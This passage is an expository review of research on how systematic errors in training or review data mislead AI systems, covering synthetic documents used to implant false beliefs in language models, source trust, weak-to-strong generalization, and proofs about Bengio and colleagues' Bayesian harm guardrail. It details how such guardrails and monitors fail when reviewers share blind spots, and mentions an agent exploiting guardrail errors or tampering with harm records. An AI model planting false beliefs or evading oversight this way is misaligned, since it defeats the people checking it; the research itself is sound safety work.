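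Random errors matter even less when only the model's most probable answer is used. If 80% of the solutions are wrong but divide evenly among 12 forms, each form gets under 7%, and the correct answer still ranks first at 20%. If the errors all followed one rule, one wrong answer would get the whole 80%. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions to test problems, the one trained on random errors was right 52.8% of the time and the one trained on a consistent rule was right 35.5% of the time. Models trained on four consistent errors for every correct solution gave the false solution the higher probability in 90% of comparisons.

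Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs, for example by changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on a mixture of true and altered paragraphs favoured the true version only 46–49% of the time. But his models are all far smaller than commercial ones, about which he makes no claims. They also started with no other knowledge, so they had nothing to check a false rule against.

### False documents and existing knowledge

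In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large language model's earlier training on extensive text protects it against errors in later training data. For each of 24 false statements, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the statement as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the mixture. One statement was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

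The experiment shows what happens when thousands of records err in the same direction, although these documents are forgeries rather than genuine data. Llama usually learned the plausible falsehoods and applied them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Its output mostly still reflected them when Slocum and colleagues warned it that its training had included something false, and during four turns of counterarguments from another model.

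Longer reasoning made almost no difference when Slocum and colleagues tested six falsehoods with another model, Qwen3-32B, which was trained to reason before answering. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that. The result is weak evidence about systems that can reason usefully for much longer or look up the answer.

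Existing knowledge helped against blatant falsehoods. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. The probability that the original model gave to a falsehood predicted fairly well whether the training would succeed (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). This probability acted much like a prior, and more data could partly overcome it. Training typically instilled the more plausible falsehoods with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while more documents helped with the blatant ones.

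In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for signs of falsehood in the internal activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A simple classifier picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but not the most plausible ones. Someone using this method to find a model's mistaken beliefs would therefore tend to miss the ones that seem most reasonable to people.

The documents had more effect when they agreed with one another and stated the falsehood directly. It made no difference whether they cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Text about genuine misconceptions usually includes some corrections among the errors, but Slocum and colleagues did not vary the share of documents that contradicted the falsehood.

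### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A Bayesian learner can discount an unreliable source if it can estimate the source's error rate. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found that ordinary training can produce something similar. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

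1. The model read definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about the people. Each definition began with one of two random strings. One string always marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other always marked definitions that did not.
2. The model read definitions of new aliases, some with each string, but no questions or answers about them.

The new definitions were all correct, yet the model later answered questions about an alias better if its definition carried the reliable string. The two strings were meaningless, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

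Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the strings less reliable. When each string marked correct definitions half of the time, the model treated the strings alike. At 95% reliability, the string had more influence than whether a particular definition agreed with the answers. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that carried a new string than with those that carried the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

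The questions and answers in this experiment served the same purpose as the auditor's checks on the reviewers, and the model could learn which string to trust only because the answers were right. If a popular misconception had shaped both the answers and one of the sources, that source would have looked reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way without anyone intending it. They used only artificial data and list testing on realistic data as future work.

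Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that citing real institutions made no difference. One possible reason the results differ is that Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model thousands of examples in which the string predicted whether a definition was right. An institution's name in an ordinary document is a much weaker clue to whether a specific claim is true.

Developers can also label training documents by source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that putting each document's web address before its text improved models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary one after 100 billion, but labelling documents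 with quality scores made no noticeable difference. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at interpreting short prompts in an artificial language.

Faster learning and better test scores don't show that a model discounts false claims from bad sources. The evidence is more direct for documents in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when such documents conflict, models favour the source with the better reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that these preferences can outweigh the content itself and persist when the prompt tells the model to avoid them. Favouring a reputable source helps while that source is right, but it would make the source's systematic errors harder to overcome.

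### Strong models trained by weaker ones

Human reviewers may eventually have to judge AI systems that know more than they do. In 2023 Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which a weak teacher model labels examples and a stronger student model learns from those labels. They found that the student can outperform its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that the two models know different things, which could explain how a student that starts out right 60% of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%.

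The reviewers' case shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose a student can distinguish every type of action and looks for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. One action in ten is harmful, and the reviewers label a random 40% of the harmful actions harmless. The true rule disagrees with 4% of all their labels, while a rule that calls every action harmless disagrees with 6%. The student therefore picks the true rule and classifies every action correctly, although the reviewers labeled only 96% correctly.

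Now suppose that the reviewers miss the same amount of harm because they overlook every leak of private data. The rule "harmful unless it is a leak" agrees with all of their labels, and the true rule still disagrees with 4%. The student therefore learns to overlook every leak too, and a more capable student would probably learn this faster.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse simple mathematical models and identify three ways in which a student can surpass its teacher:

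- The teacher may have fitted its own training data too closely, and the student can compensate by penalizing complicated fits more heavily.
- The student's preference among possible fits may suit the task better.
- The student may learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and use its own earlier training for the features that the teacher cannot capture.

The last of these may help with consistent errors, since the student might already have learned that leaks do harm. It could then generalize correctly to leaks the reviewers never labelled. It is less clear that this would work if the reviewers had labelled thousands of leaks "harmless", because those labels would contradict what the student had learned.

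A guardrail would need calibrated probabilities as well as accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that researchers had not sufficiently studied whether the student's probabilities are calibrated. A student that learned to ignore leaks could give each leak a very low probability of harm, and the guardrail would let it through.

### Inferring preferences with a wrong model of human error

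An AI system can also learn what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system cannot separate a person's wishes from their mistakes using behaviour alone, so researchers have to assume something about the mistakes. They often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but sometimes slip at random. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

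Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated irrational people and tested how well a learner could infer their wishes. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality, in which people choose rationally apart from random errors, did far more damage to the inferences than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead heads for the one reward in view, unaware of a larger one elsewhere. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers from this choice that the chosen reward is nearly as large as the other. A learner that knows the type of irrationality can sometimes infer a person's wishes better than it could from perfectly rational behaviour.

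No model of human error will be exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small mistake in the model can cause a large mistake about what people want. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, the true model of the person could be extremely close to the assumed one and still lead to a very different conclusion.

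The two models have to differ exactly where the data fall, as in the brittleness results of Owhadi and colleagues. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

They also give a condition that rules out such cases. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed model of behaviour from the true one, both taken at the person's true preferences. Suppose that under both models the logarithm of each action's probability is a concave function of the unknown quantity, with a curvature of at least c. Then, on average over data sets,

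(inferred value − true value)² ≤ (2/c) × D

For the reviewers who miss 40% of harm while the learner assumes they miss none, D is 0.0102 and c is 0.36, so the bound limits the learner's error to about 0.24. The actual error is 0.04. The bound does not shrink as records accumulate, so it does not guarantee that a learner with a wrong error model will reach the truth. But a better error model lowers the largest error the learner can make.

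Hong and colleagues first tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid. Some underestimated how often they would slip in an unintended direction, and others were short-sighted. The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the position of the pad from the way people flew. Many of the ten players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect flying put the pad in the wrong place. The error fell steadily as Hong and colleagues made the learner's model of the pilot more like the real players.

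In each of these tests the learner had to find a single number, and the theory assumes that the data are enough to identify it. What people want from an AI system is far more complicated, and several answers may fit the data equally well. Hong and colleagues also mention that Shah and colleagues had tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. In Lunar Lander, the researchers could build an accurate model of the pilots' mistakes because they had placed the landing pad themselves.

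## A Bayesian bound on harm and its dependence on the data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that judges each action by the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible. This can reduce the danger of overconfidence because the guardrail doesn't rely on a single estimate of risk. They prove that this rule will probably never understate the true risk. But the proof assumes that the data come from one of the hypotheses, and that assumption can fail when reviewers miss harm.

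### Judging by the most pessimistic theory

Bengio and colleagues call the hypotheses theories, each of which predicts the data and gives a probability that a proposed action will do harm. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote fails if that person is in the minority. If the committee allows an action only when every member considers it safe enough, the member who is right must have agreed to it. The posterior determines which theories are on the committee, since some explain the data much better than others.

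Take the learner that trusts its reviewers completely and considers only two harm rates, 0.10 and 0.02, at even odds. If all the actions are alike and the guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 5%, it will block everything while the 0.10 theory remains plausible and allow everything once that theory becomes implausible.

### The bound for independent records

The simpler result applies when the records are independent draws from the true theory. If the set of theories is countable, no two theories predict the same data, and the true theory has a prior probability above zero, then the posterior converges on the truth by Doob's theorem.

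The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its predicted probability of harm, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of records, this prediction is never below the true probability of harm. Let p and h be the posterior and the predicted harm of the chosen theory, and p\* and h\* those of the true theory. The chosen theory has the largest product, so p × h ≥ p\* × h\*. With enough records, the true theory has the highest posterior, so p\* ≥ p. Therefore p\* × h ≥ p\* × h\*, and h ≥ h\*.

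The theorem does not give the number of records needed, and the guardrail can choose the wrong theory before that number is reached. Suppose the true theory has a harm rate of 0.10 and a posterior of only 0.1, while a false theory has a harm rate of 0.02 and a posterior of 0.9. The product of posterior and harm rate is 0.010 for the true theory and 0.018 for the false one, so the guardrail chooses the false theory and uses a risk of 2%. With these harm rates, it chooses correctly only when the posterior of the true theory is above one sixth.

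Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing from the list, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting theories. The bound on harm can then fail, because those theories may understate the harm.

### The bound for dependent records

An AI system that learns from its records will change what it does, which affects what it records next. The second result therefore drops the assumption of independence. It also allows different theories to predict the same data.

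The designer first chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory belongs to the plausible set if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in this set predicts. Let δ be the chance of failure the designer will accept. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever. In that case the guardrail never understates the risk of any action.

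With only two theories, the lower-ranked one stays in the set exactly as long as its posterior is at least α. For δ = 0.01 and even priors, α must be just under 0.005. If the true harm rate is 0.02 and the reviewers are perfect, the 0.10 theory will typically drop out after about 103 records, and the guardrail will start to allow actions. The guardrail can therefore be useful and still keep its guarantee, at least in this small example.

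Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require working out the set. It equals the largest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. Before any records arrive, the bound is 0.05/0.005 = 10 in the example, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

### Why the true theory stays plausible

The proof uses W = 1/p\*, the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. The main step is showing that W is a supermartingale, meaning that it does not rise on average from one step to the next.

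Write pⱼ for the current posterior of theory j and Pⱼ(z) for the probability that it gives to the next record being z. Write P\*(z) for the probability under the true theory. By Bayes' rule, a record z changes W to

Σⱼ pⱼ Pⱼ(z) / [p\* P\*(z)]

The average of the next W weights each of these values by the probability of z. That probability is P\*(z), because the records come from the true theory, so it cancels:

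average next W = Σ P\*(z) × Σⱼ pⱼ Pⱼ(z) / [p\* P\*(z)] = (1/p\*) × Σⱼ pⱼ Σ Pⱼ(z) = 1/p\*

where the sums without a subscript run over the possible records. The last step holds because each theory's probabilities add up to one, and so do the posteriors. If some records are impossible under the true theory, those terms are missing and the average can be lower than W.

In the example with two theories at even odds, W starts at 2. If 0.10 is the true rate, a "harmful" record lowers W to 1.2 and a "harmless" one raises it to about 2.089. With perfect reviewers, the average is 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 2.089, which is again 2.

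The second step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a supermartingale is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price does not rise on average. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, an investor could make a profit on average by buying the share and waiting for that price, which is impossible.

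W starts at one divided by the true theory's prior, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. In that case, since α is below δ times the prior, the true theory remains in the plausible set, so the set's highest prediction of harm is at least as high as the true theory's.

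Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had used the same supermartingale in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), where a learner imitates a demonstrator and keeps a set of policies that very probably includes the demonstrator's own.

Bengio and colleagues show that the floor cannot be raised in general. Suppose that the first record is a 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with certainty under a false one, and that both theories make the same predictions from then on. If the first record is a 1, which happens with probability δ, the true theory's probability falls to roughly δ times its prior, provided that prior was small, and later records cannot raise it because both theories predict them equally well.

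### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling problem, known as a bandit. An agent chooses among ten actions, each described by ten random yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, so there are 1,024 possible theories, and the agent starts by giving them equal probability. It can act up to 25 times and sees a noisy reward after each action. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit "explodes" and the episode ends. The agent therefore seeks the same high rewards that cause the harm, much as a company's search for profit can conflict with safety.

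The comparison covered 10,000 episodes and several guardrails. One averaged the predicted harm over the posterior, and another cheated by using the true theory. The results for the guardrail with the plausible set depended heavily on α:

- With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α near 1, it rejected very little, and explosions were frequent.
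- In between, it behaved much like the guardrail that averages, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

The guardrail for independent records was about as cautious as the other guardrail was at a low α, although this problem violates the first guardrail's assumptions. Even the cheating guardrail often failed when it allowed risks of up to 10% per action. With a 10% risk on each action, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

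A 99% guarantee requires α to be below 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001, and at values that small the guardrail blocks nearly everything. If α is 1/1,024 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When an action's true risk was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk.

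On this evidence, the guardrail has no clear advantage over simple averaging once α is high enough for the agent to do anything. The simulations also drew every reward from one of the 1,024 theories and reported it to the agent correctly, so they did not test the guardrail on false records.

### What the designers leave open

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first of six open problems, since a simple theory that fits all the data might still classify harmless actions as harmful. The other five concern how to build such a guardrail. A designer has to estimate the posterior, search for the most pessimistic plausible theory before each action, work with partial theories because complete ones are too large, and turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. A neural network would have to do much of this, and the agent might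 learn to exploit its mistakes.

In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author agrees that the hard part is getting the Bayesian oracle that the paper assumes. The co-author expects this to require advances such as solving eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when human checkers cannot tell whether the report is true. The co-author describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", which is more modest than a formal proof of safety.

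The paper also requires a process that produces information about harm, but leaves building that process to future work. Six months earlier, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio had assumed that such data are "genuine and not consistently erroneous", because otherwise the posterior could lead to completely wrong conclusions.

### The step that missed harm breaks

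In the proof, P\*(z) cancels because it is both the probability of a record under the true theory and the frequency with which that record occurs. If the reviewers miss harm and the theories don't account for those misses, these two numbers differ.

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.10 but the reviewers miss 60% of harm, so only 4% of records are labelled "harmful". If W starts at 2, its next value averages 0.04 × 1.2 + 0.96 × 2.089, or about 2.053. Because W now rises on average, Ville's inequality no longer applies.

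As in the earlier tipping-point calculation, each record lowers the log odds for 0.10 over 0.02 by about 0.0174 on average. With even priors and δ = 0.01, the theorem's floor for the true theory is a posterior of 0.005, or odds of 1 to 199. Since ln 199 is about 5.29, the theory falls below the floor after about 5.29/0.0174, or 305, records. The theorem's limit on the chance of ever falling below the floor was 1%, but the chance of being below it is about 88% after 1,000 records and more than 99% after 3,000.

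The definition of the plausible set leads to the same result. With two theories and α just under 0.005, the 0.10 theory leaves the set when it reaches the floor. The guardrail then puts the risk at 2% and allows every action, although one in ten does harm. A smaller α only delays this, by about 400 records if α is divided by a thousand. With more theories, one whose posterior is below α can remain in the set if enough probability belongs to theories ranked below it, but this does not help once a single false theory has nearly all of the probability. The rule for independent records fails even sooner, after about 93 records on average.

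The guarantee can fail even if the learner eventually reaches the truth. If the reviewers miss 40% of harm, the records still favour 0.10 over 0.02 in the long run. Yet W rises on average, and the true theory has about a 30% chance of falling below the floor at some point, compared with about 0.5% if the reviewers are perfect. While it is below the floor, the guardrail would allow actions it should block. In this example, the 1% limit holds only if the reviewers miss less than roughly 8% of harm.

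Economists who study learning from wrong models have met the same obstacle. According to *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), the usual martingale argument shows that a learner's beliefs converge if its prior is right about the world, but guarantees nothing under the true distribution if the prior excludes that distribution. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) describes a similar loss of the guarantee when people learn from one another's choices, and finds that they don't always reach the truth. In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii partly restore the martingale argument by ranking models by how accurately they predict. Their conditions determine when beliefs converge, though not necessarily to the truth.

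More computing power would not help the reviewers' learner either. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that more computation can bring a network's estimates closer to the exact posterior without unlimited data, but the calculation here already uses the exact posterior.

Bengio would have the system consider every plausible interpretation of harm, given the whole of human culture, instead of asking people to label examples, which he thinks a system could too easily overfit. This would make the system less dependent on any one group of reviewers, but a blind spot found in most of the written record could still have the same effect as a blind spot among reviewers.

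### Adding the reviewers' errors to the theories

The guarantee returns in full if one of the theories describes the reviewers correctly. A theory must then specify both a harm rate and a miss rate. Suppose that there are three, and that all of them predict 4% "harmful" records:

| Harm rate | Share of harm missed | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.10 (true) | 60% | 0.09 |
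| 0.40 | 90% | 0.01 |

The records cannot distinguish these theories, so their posteriors stay equal to their priors. An ordinary average would put the risk at 4.9% forever, and a guardrail set at 5% would allow every action. With δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.0009, so all three theories stay in the plausible set and the guardrail blocks every action. A strength of the second result is that pessimism protects against harm even when the data cannot identify the harm rate.

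The drawback is that the guardrail uses a risk of 40%, four times the true figure, no matter how many records arrive. Removing the most pessimistic theory would require an α above 0.01 and lower the guarantee to about 89%. Better data would help more. If an auditor re-examined about 20 randomly chosen "harmless" records, that theory would typically drop out, because it predicts that more than a third of those actions did harm.

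The designer also has to set α without knowing which theory is true or what prior probability it has. Under a prior that favours simplicity, the true theory may start with odds of only 1 to 1,024, as in the earlier example. A 99% guarantee then requires an α of about one in 100,000. With a higher α, the theorem no longer guarantees that the true theory will stay in the set.

An error model that is only partly right can still help. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.10 and reviewers miss 60% of harm, so 4% of records are marked "harmful". One theory has the right harm rate but assumes reviewers miss only 40%, so it predicts 6%. The other assumes a harm rate of 0.02 and perfect reviewers, so it predicts 2%. The first theory fits the data better, and its probability eventually approaches 1. But starting from even odds, that probability has about a 40% chance of falling below the 0.005 floor first.

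Another approach allows for a limited amount of error without describing how it arises. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) does this for statistical tests. It reduces each record's contribution to the evidence by an amount that depends on how much contamination is possible. The accumulated evidence is then a supermartingale again, even if the contamination changes over time in response to earlier data.

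In a simple version for the reviewers, the learner allows for six records in every 100 being wrong. It divides every factor in favour of 0.02 over 0.10 by 1.053, which is just enough to keep the average factor from exceeding 1 when the reviewers miss 60% of harm. But this also removes almost everything the learner could learn from the records. If the true harm rate were 0.02 and the reviewers were perfect, the corrected evidence still would not build up against 0.10, so the guardrail would keep blocking a system that is safe by the guardrail's own standard.

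### Recorded harm and actual harm

Bengio and colleagues examine what happens when records of harm are wrong by comparing a theory about whether harm has occurred with one about whether anyone records it as having occurred. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so even perfect records provide no evidence for the theory about actual harm over the other. When the recording first fails, the record matches the other theory's prediction, and the probability of the theory about actual harm can be expected to fall, "perhaps dramatically".

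For example, suppose other evidence shows that ten actions did harm, but the reviewers mark six of them "harmless". The theory about actual harm gave each action a 99% chance of a "harmful" record, while the theory about recorded harm gave each a 40% chance. The ten records favour the second theory by more than a billion to 1. The first theory is right about every action, but it loses because it equates the reviewers' verdicts with the facts.

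The guardrail can still prevent a first failure in some cases. With a small enough α, both theories will very probably stay in the plausible set until the recording fails. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block an AI system's first attempt to tamper with them. The guardrail offers little protection against reviewers who have missed harm from the beginning. If they miss 60% of it, there is about a 0.2% chance that the first 100 records contain no missed harm.

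One can also keep the theorem by reading it as a bound on recorded harm. If reviewers mark 4% of actions "harmful", then the theory that 4% of actions are marked "harmful" is exactly right. If that theory is on the list and α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably never understate the chance that an action is marked "harmful". But if the list contains only 2% and 10%, the guardrail settles on 2%, which is half of even the recorded rate.

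A limit on recorded harm gives a limit on actual harm only if something is known about how much harm the reviewers miss. If they miss a share m of it, the recorded rate is at least h × (1 − m), so the actual harm rate h is at most the recorded rate divided by 1 − m. False alarms raise the recorded rate, which only makes this limit more cautious. If the recorded rate is 4% and an audit shows that the reviewers miss at most 70% of harm, the limit is about 13%, and a guardrail set at 5% would block the actions. If the designer merely assumes that the reviewers miss at most 10%, the limit would be 4.4%, and the guardrail would let every action through.

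## The Scientist AI safety argument and errors in its data

The 2024 harm bound takes the posterior as given. In practice a neural network would have to approximate it, and a network might do well in training yet give wrong answers where they matter most. In their 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that their proposed training is very unlikely to produce such a network. They also describe a way of preparing the data that keeps doubtful claims from entering as facts. But their theorem compares the network with the posterior, so it doesn't protect against errors in the data that make the posterior itself wrong.

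### The Predictor and its guardrail

The central part of the Scientist AI is a network called the Predictor. It takes a statement in ordinary language, with or without a context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, gives 0.05 as a possible answer for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". A language model, by contrast, produces probabilities for the next piece of text.

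Write Dₙ for the n training records and P₀ for the prior. The target of training is the posterior

Pₙ = P₀( · | Dₙ)

Training lowers a penalty that reaches zero only when the Predictor, Q, matches Pₙ on every query. The penalty must not depend on what happens in the world after the Predictor answers, a requirement that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. To explain why, LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts its results. He can make his forecasts accurate by predicting defeat and then losing on purpose. A network rewarded for accurately forecasting events it can influence might learn to do the same.

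A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that could help answer a query. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system can average over them to reach its answer.

Before releasing an answer, a program around the Predictor queries it for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer raises the log odds of harm by at least a set amount α, the program withholds it. An increase from 1% to 3%, for example, raises the log odds by about 1.1. The same kind of query can check an action proposed by another AI system. This guardrail uses a probability of harm averaged over the theories, whereas the 2024 bound uses the most pessimistic plausible theory.

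### Turning doubtful claims into true records

Much of what people write is false, so a system trained on it as fact would learn falsehoods. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that even when a statement is false, it is true that a particular source made it at a particular time. For example, Ptolemy did write that the Sun goes round the Earth, even though it doesn't.

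Contextualization rewrites the training data accordingly. It sorts every record into one of two kinds:

- A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement.
- A communication act states that a named source said or wrote something, with the place and date.

Most text, including greetings and expressions of taste, goes into the second group. When a communication act contains a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the hidden variables, which the learner never observes and has to infer. The learner can then consider whether the author made the claim because it is true, or because of a mistake or a motive.

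Suppose 10% of actions do harm, and reviewers miss 40% of the harmful actions but raise no false alarms. If the learner treats a reviewer's label of "harmless" as a fact, it assigns zero probability to the action having done harm. If it treats only "the reviewer wrote 'harmless'" as a fact, and knows the miss rate, it assigns a probability of 4.3%. A guardrail can use that figure, and later evidence about the action can change it.

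The gain is largest for claims that many people repeat. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized text would mainly learn more about the people who make it. The idea, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), is that a false belief explains all that text better than a flat Earth does.

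That works for the flat Earth because plenty of other evidence contradicts it. When there is little other evidence about a claim, the result depends on how the learner models the sources. Suppose 1,000 web pages state that a new product is safe, and each page is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. If the learner treats the pages as independent, the odds in favour of the claim are about 10³⁰¹ to 1. If it assumes they all copied one press release, the odds are 2 to 1. Sources and dates may help the learner notice the copying, but all 1,000 contextualized records are true whether or not the pages were copied.

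When contextualization works, it therefore stops the learner from confusing a claim with a fact, but the reviewers' miss rate remains unknown. If all the reviewers overlook the same harm, the learner has true records of what they wrote and may still be unable to identify the bias. This is better than assuming perfect reviewers, because the learner can at least remain in doubt.

### What the argument assumes about the data

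Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. Their account of the posterior relies on several conditions:

- At least one causal model available to the learner is correct.
- The data are informative about the true causal structure.
- Only true things enter the data as observed.
- Nobody has selected the data to make the deployed posterior bring about a particular effect.
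- Any errors in contextualization are rare.

A correct model has to reproduce the true distribution of everything in the framework, including the choice of what to record. For the reviewers, it would have to describe their guidelines and how actions reach their file. Bengio and colleagues support the claim that the learner's very wide set of models includes a correct one by citing the Church–Turing thesis that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

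The prior favours short models, but enough data can overcome this if the models make different predictions. A correct model that is 100 bits longer than a false one starts with odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against it. If each record adds an average of 0.01 to the natural log odds in its favour, the odds become even after about 7,000 records. If the two models make the same predictions about the records, the odds stay at 10³⁰ to 1 however many records there are.

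The condition that the data be informative does not rule out this last case. It requires the data to reveal, in the limit, as much about the causal model as all the observable variables together would. Observable variables are those that could enter the data directly, along with whatever follows from them. If audit results could enter the data, the data must eventually contain the information in them to meet the condition. But if nobody could ever detect a certain kind of leak, the leak is not an observable variable, and the data can be fully "informative" in this sense without determining how often such leaks occur.

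Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial selection, meaning selection aimed at a particular effect, and think it would be difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident. Ordinary selective reporting has no such aim but can still mislead the learner, as in the earlier file of true records. The framework's selection variables can correct for it only with outside information about reporting.

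Even if errors are rare overall, the data can be wrong about every case of one kind. Suppose silent leaks make up one action in 1,000, all of them do harm, and the pipeline enters each as "did no harm" in the form reserved for facts. If everything else is right, 99.9% of the records are true. After a million actions, the learner's data include 1,000 leaks, all marked harmless. Starting from a flat prior, the learner estimates about a 0.1% chance that a leak does harm, so a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% will let every leak through.

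Bengio and colleagues recommend checks on data quality, and more uncertainty and abstention in safety-critical uses. The checks could catch a misread instrument or a garbled date, but would be less likely to catch an error that their designers share.

### A false measurement entered as fact

When the learner conditions on the data, it treats every factual observation as true with probability 1. Suppose one action in ten leaks private data. An automatic monitor misses a tenth of the leaks and never raises false alarms. It reports no leak for action 17, which did leak data. Two investigators, each right 99% of the time, later examine the action independently, and both report a leak.

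| Evidence about action 17 | If the record reads "the monitor reported no leak" | If the record reads "there was no leak" |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 1 to 90 | Leak impossible |
| One investigator reports a leak | 1.1 to 1 | Leak impossible |
| Two investigators report a leak | 109 to 1 | Leak impossible |

The middle column gives the odds that there was a leak. In the last column the probability is zero, and no amount of testimony can raise it.

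Errors in the data also distort the learner's other beliefs. With a leak ruled out, the learner has to conclude that investigators who report one are wrong. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether a new investigator is right 99% of the time or merely guesses. If this investigator correctly reports leaks in three actions that the data list as free of leaks, the learner reaches odds of 125,000 to 1 that the investigator is guessing. It will then discount what the investigator says about other actions.

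A false fact can also eliminate a true theory, as one wrong label did when the learner assumed perfect labels. If two factual observations contradict each other, the data as a whole have probability zero, so the posterior is undefined. This would happen if two good thermometers in the same room read 20.0°C and 20.1°C and both readings were entered as the room's temperature.

The remedy is to record what each instrument displayed and treat the temperature as a hidden variable. The definition of a factual observation as a "directly measured value" allows this, but some published examples go beyond direct measurements. LawZero's examples of factual statements include Zagreb's average temperature in 2024 (55.9°F) and the claim that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. By contrast, in his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio classes even a scientific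 paper's claims as communication acts.

Bengio accepts that few direct observations will qualify as facts if only reliable data are admitted. These observations are the plainest examples of how to answer questions phrased as facts, which the system will later have to do. Their scarcity is partly why the Explainer must treat the truth of each claim as a hidden variable, which gives the Predictor practice in judging facts that nobody has recorded as such. The stricter the pipeline, the more the design depends on the learner inferring those facts correctly from what people say.

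### What the safety theorem covers

The designers begin by specifying a harmful event H, such as the loss of people's ability to shut the system down. The risk that a Predictor Q adds is

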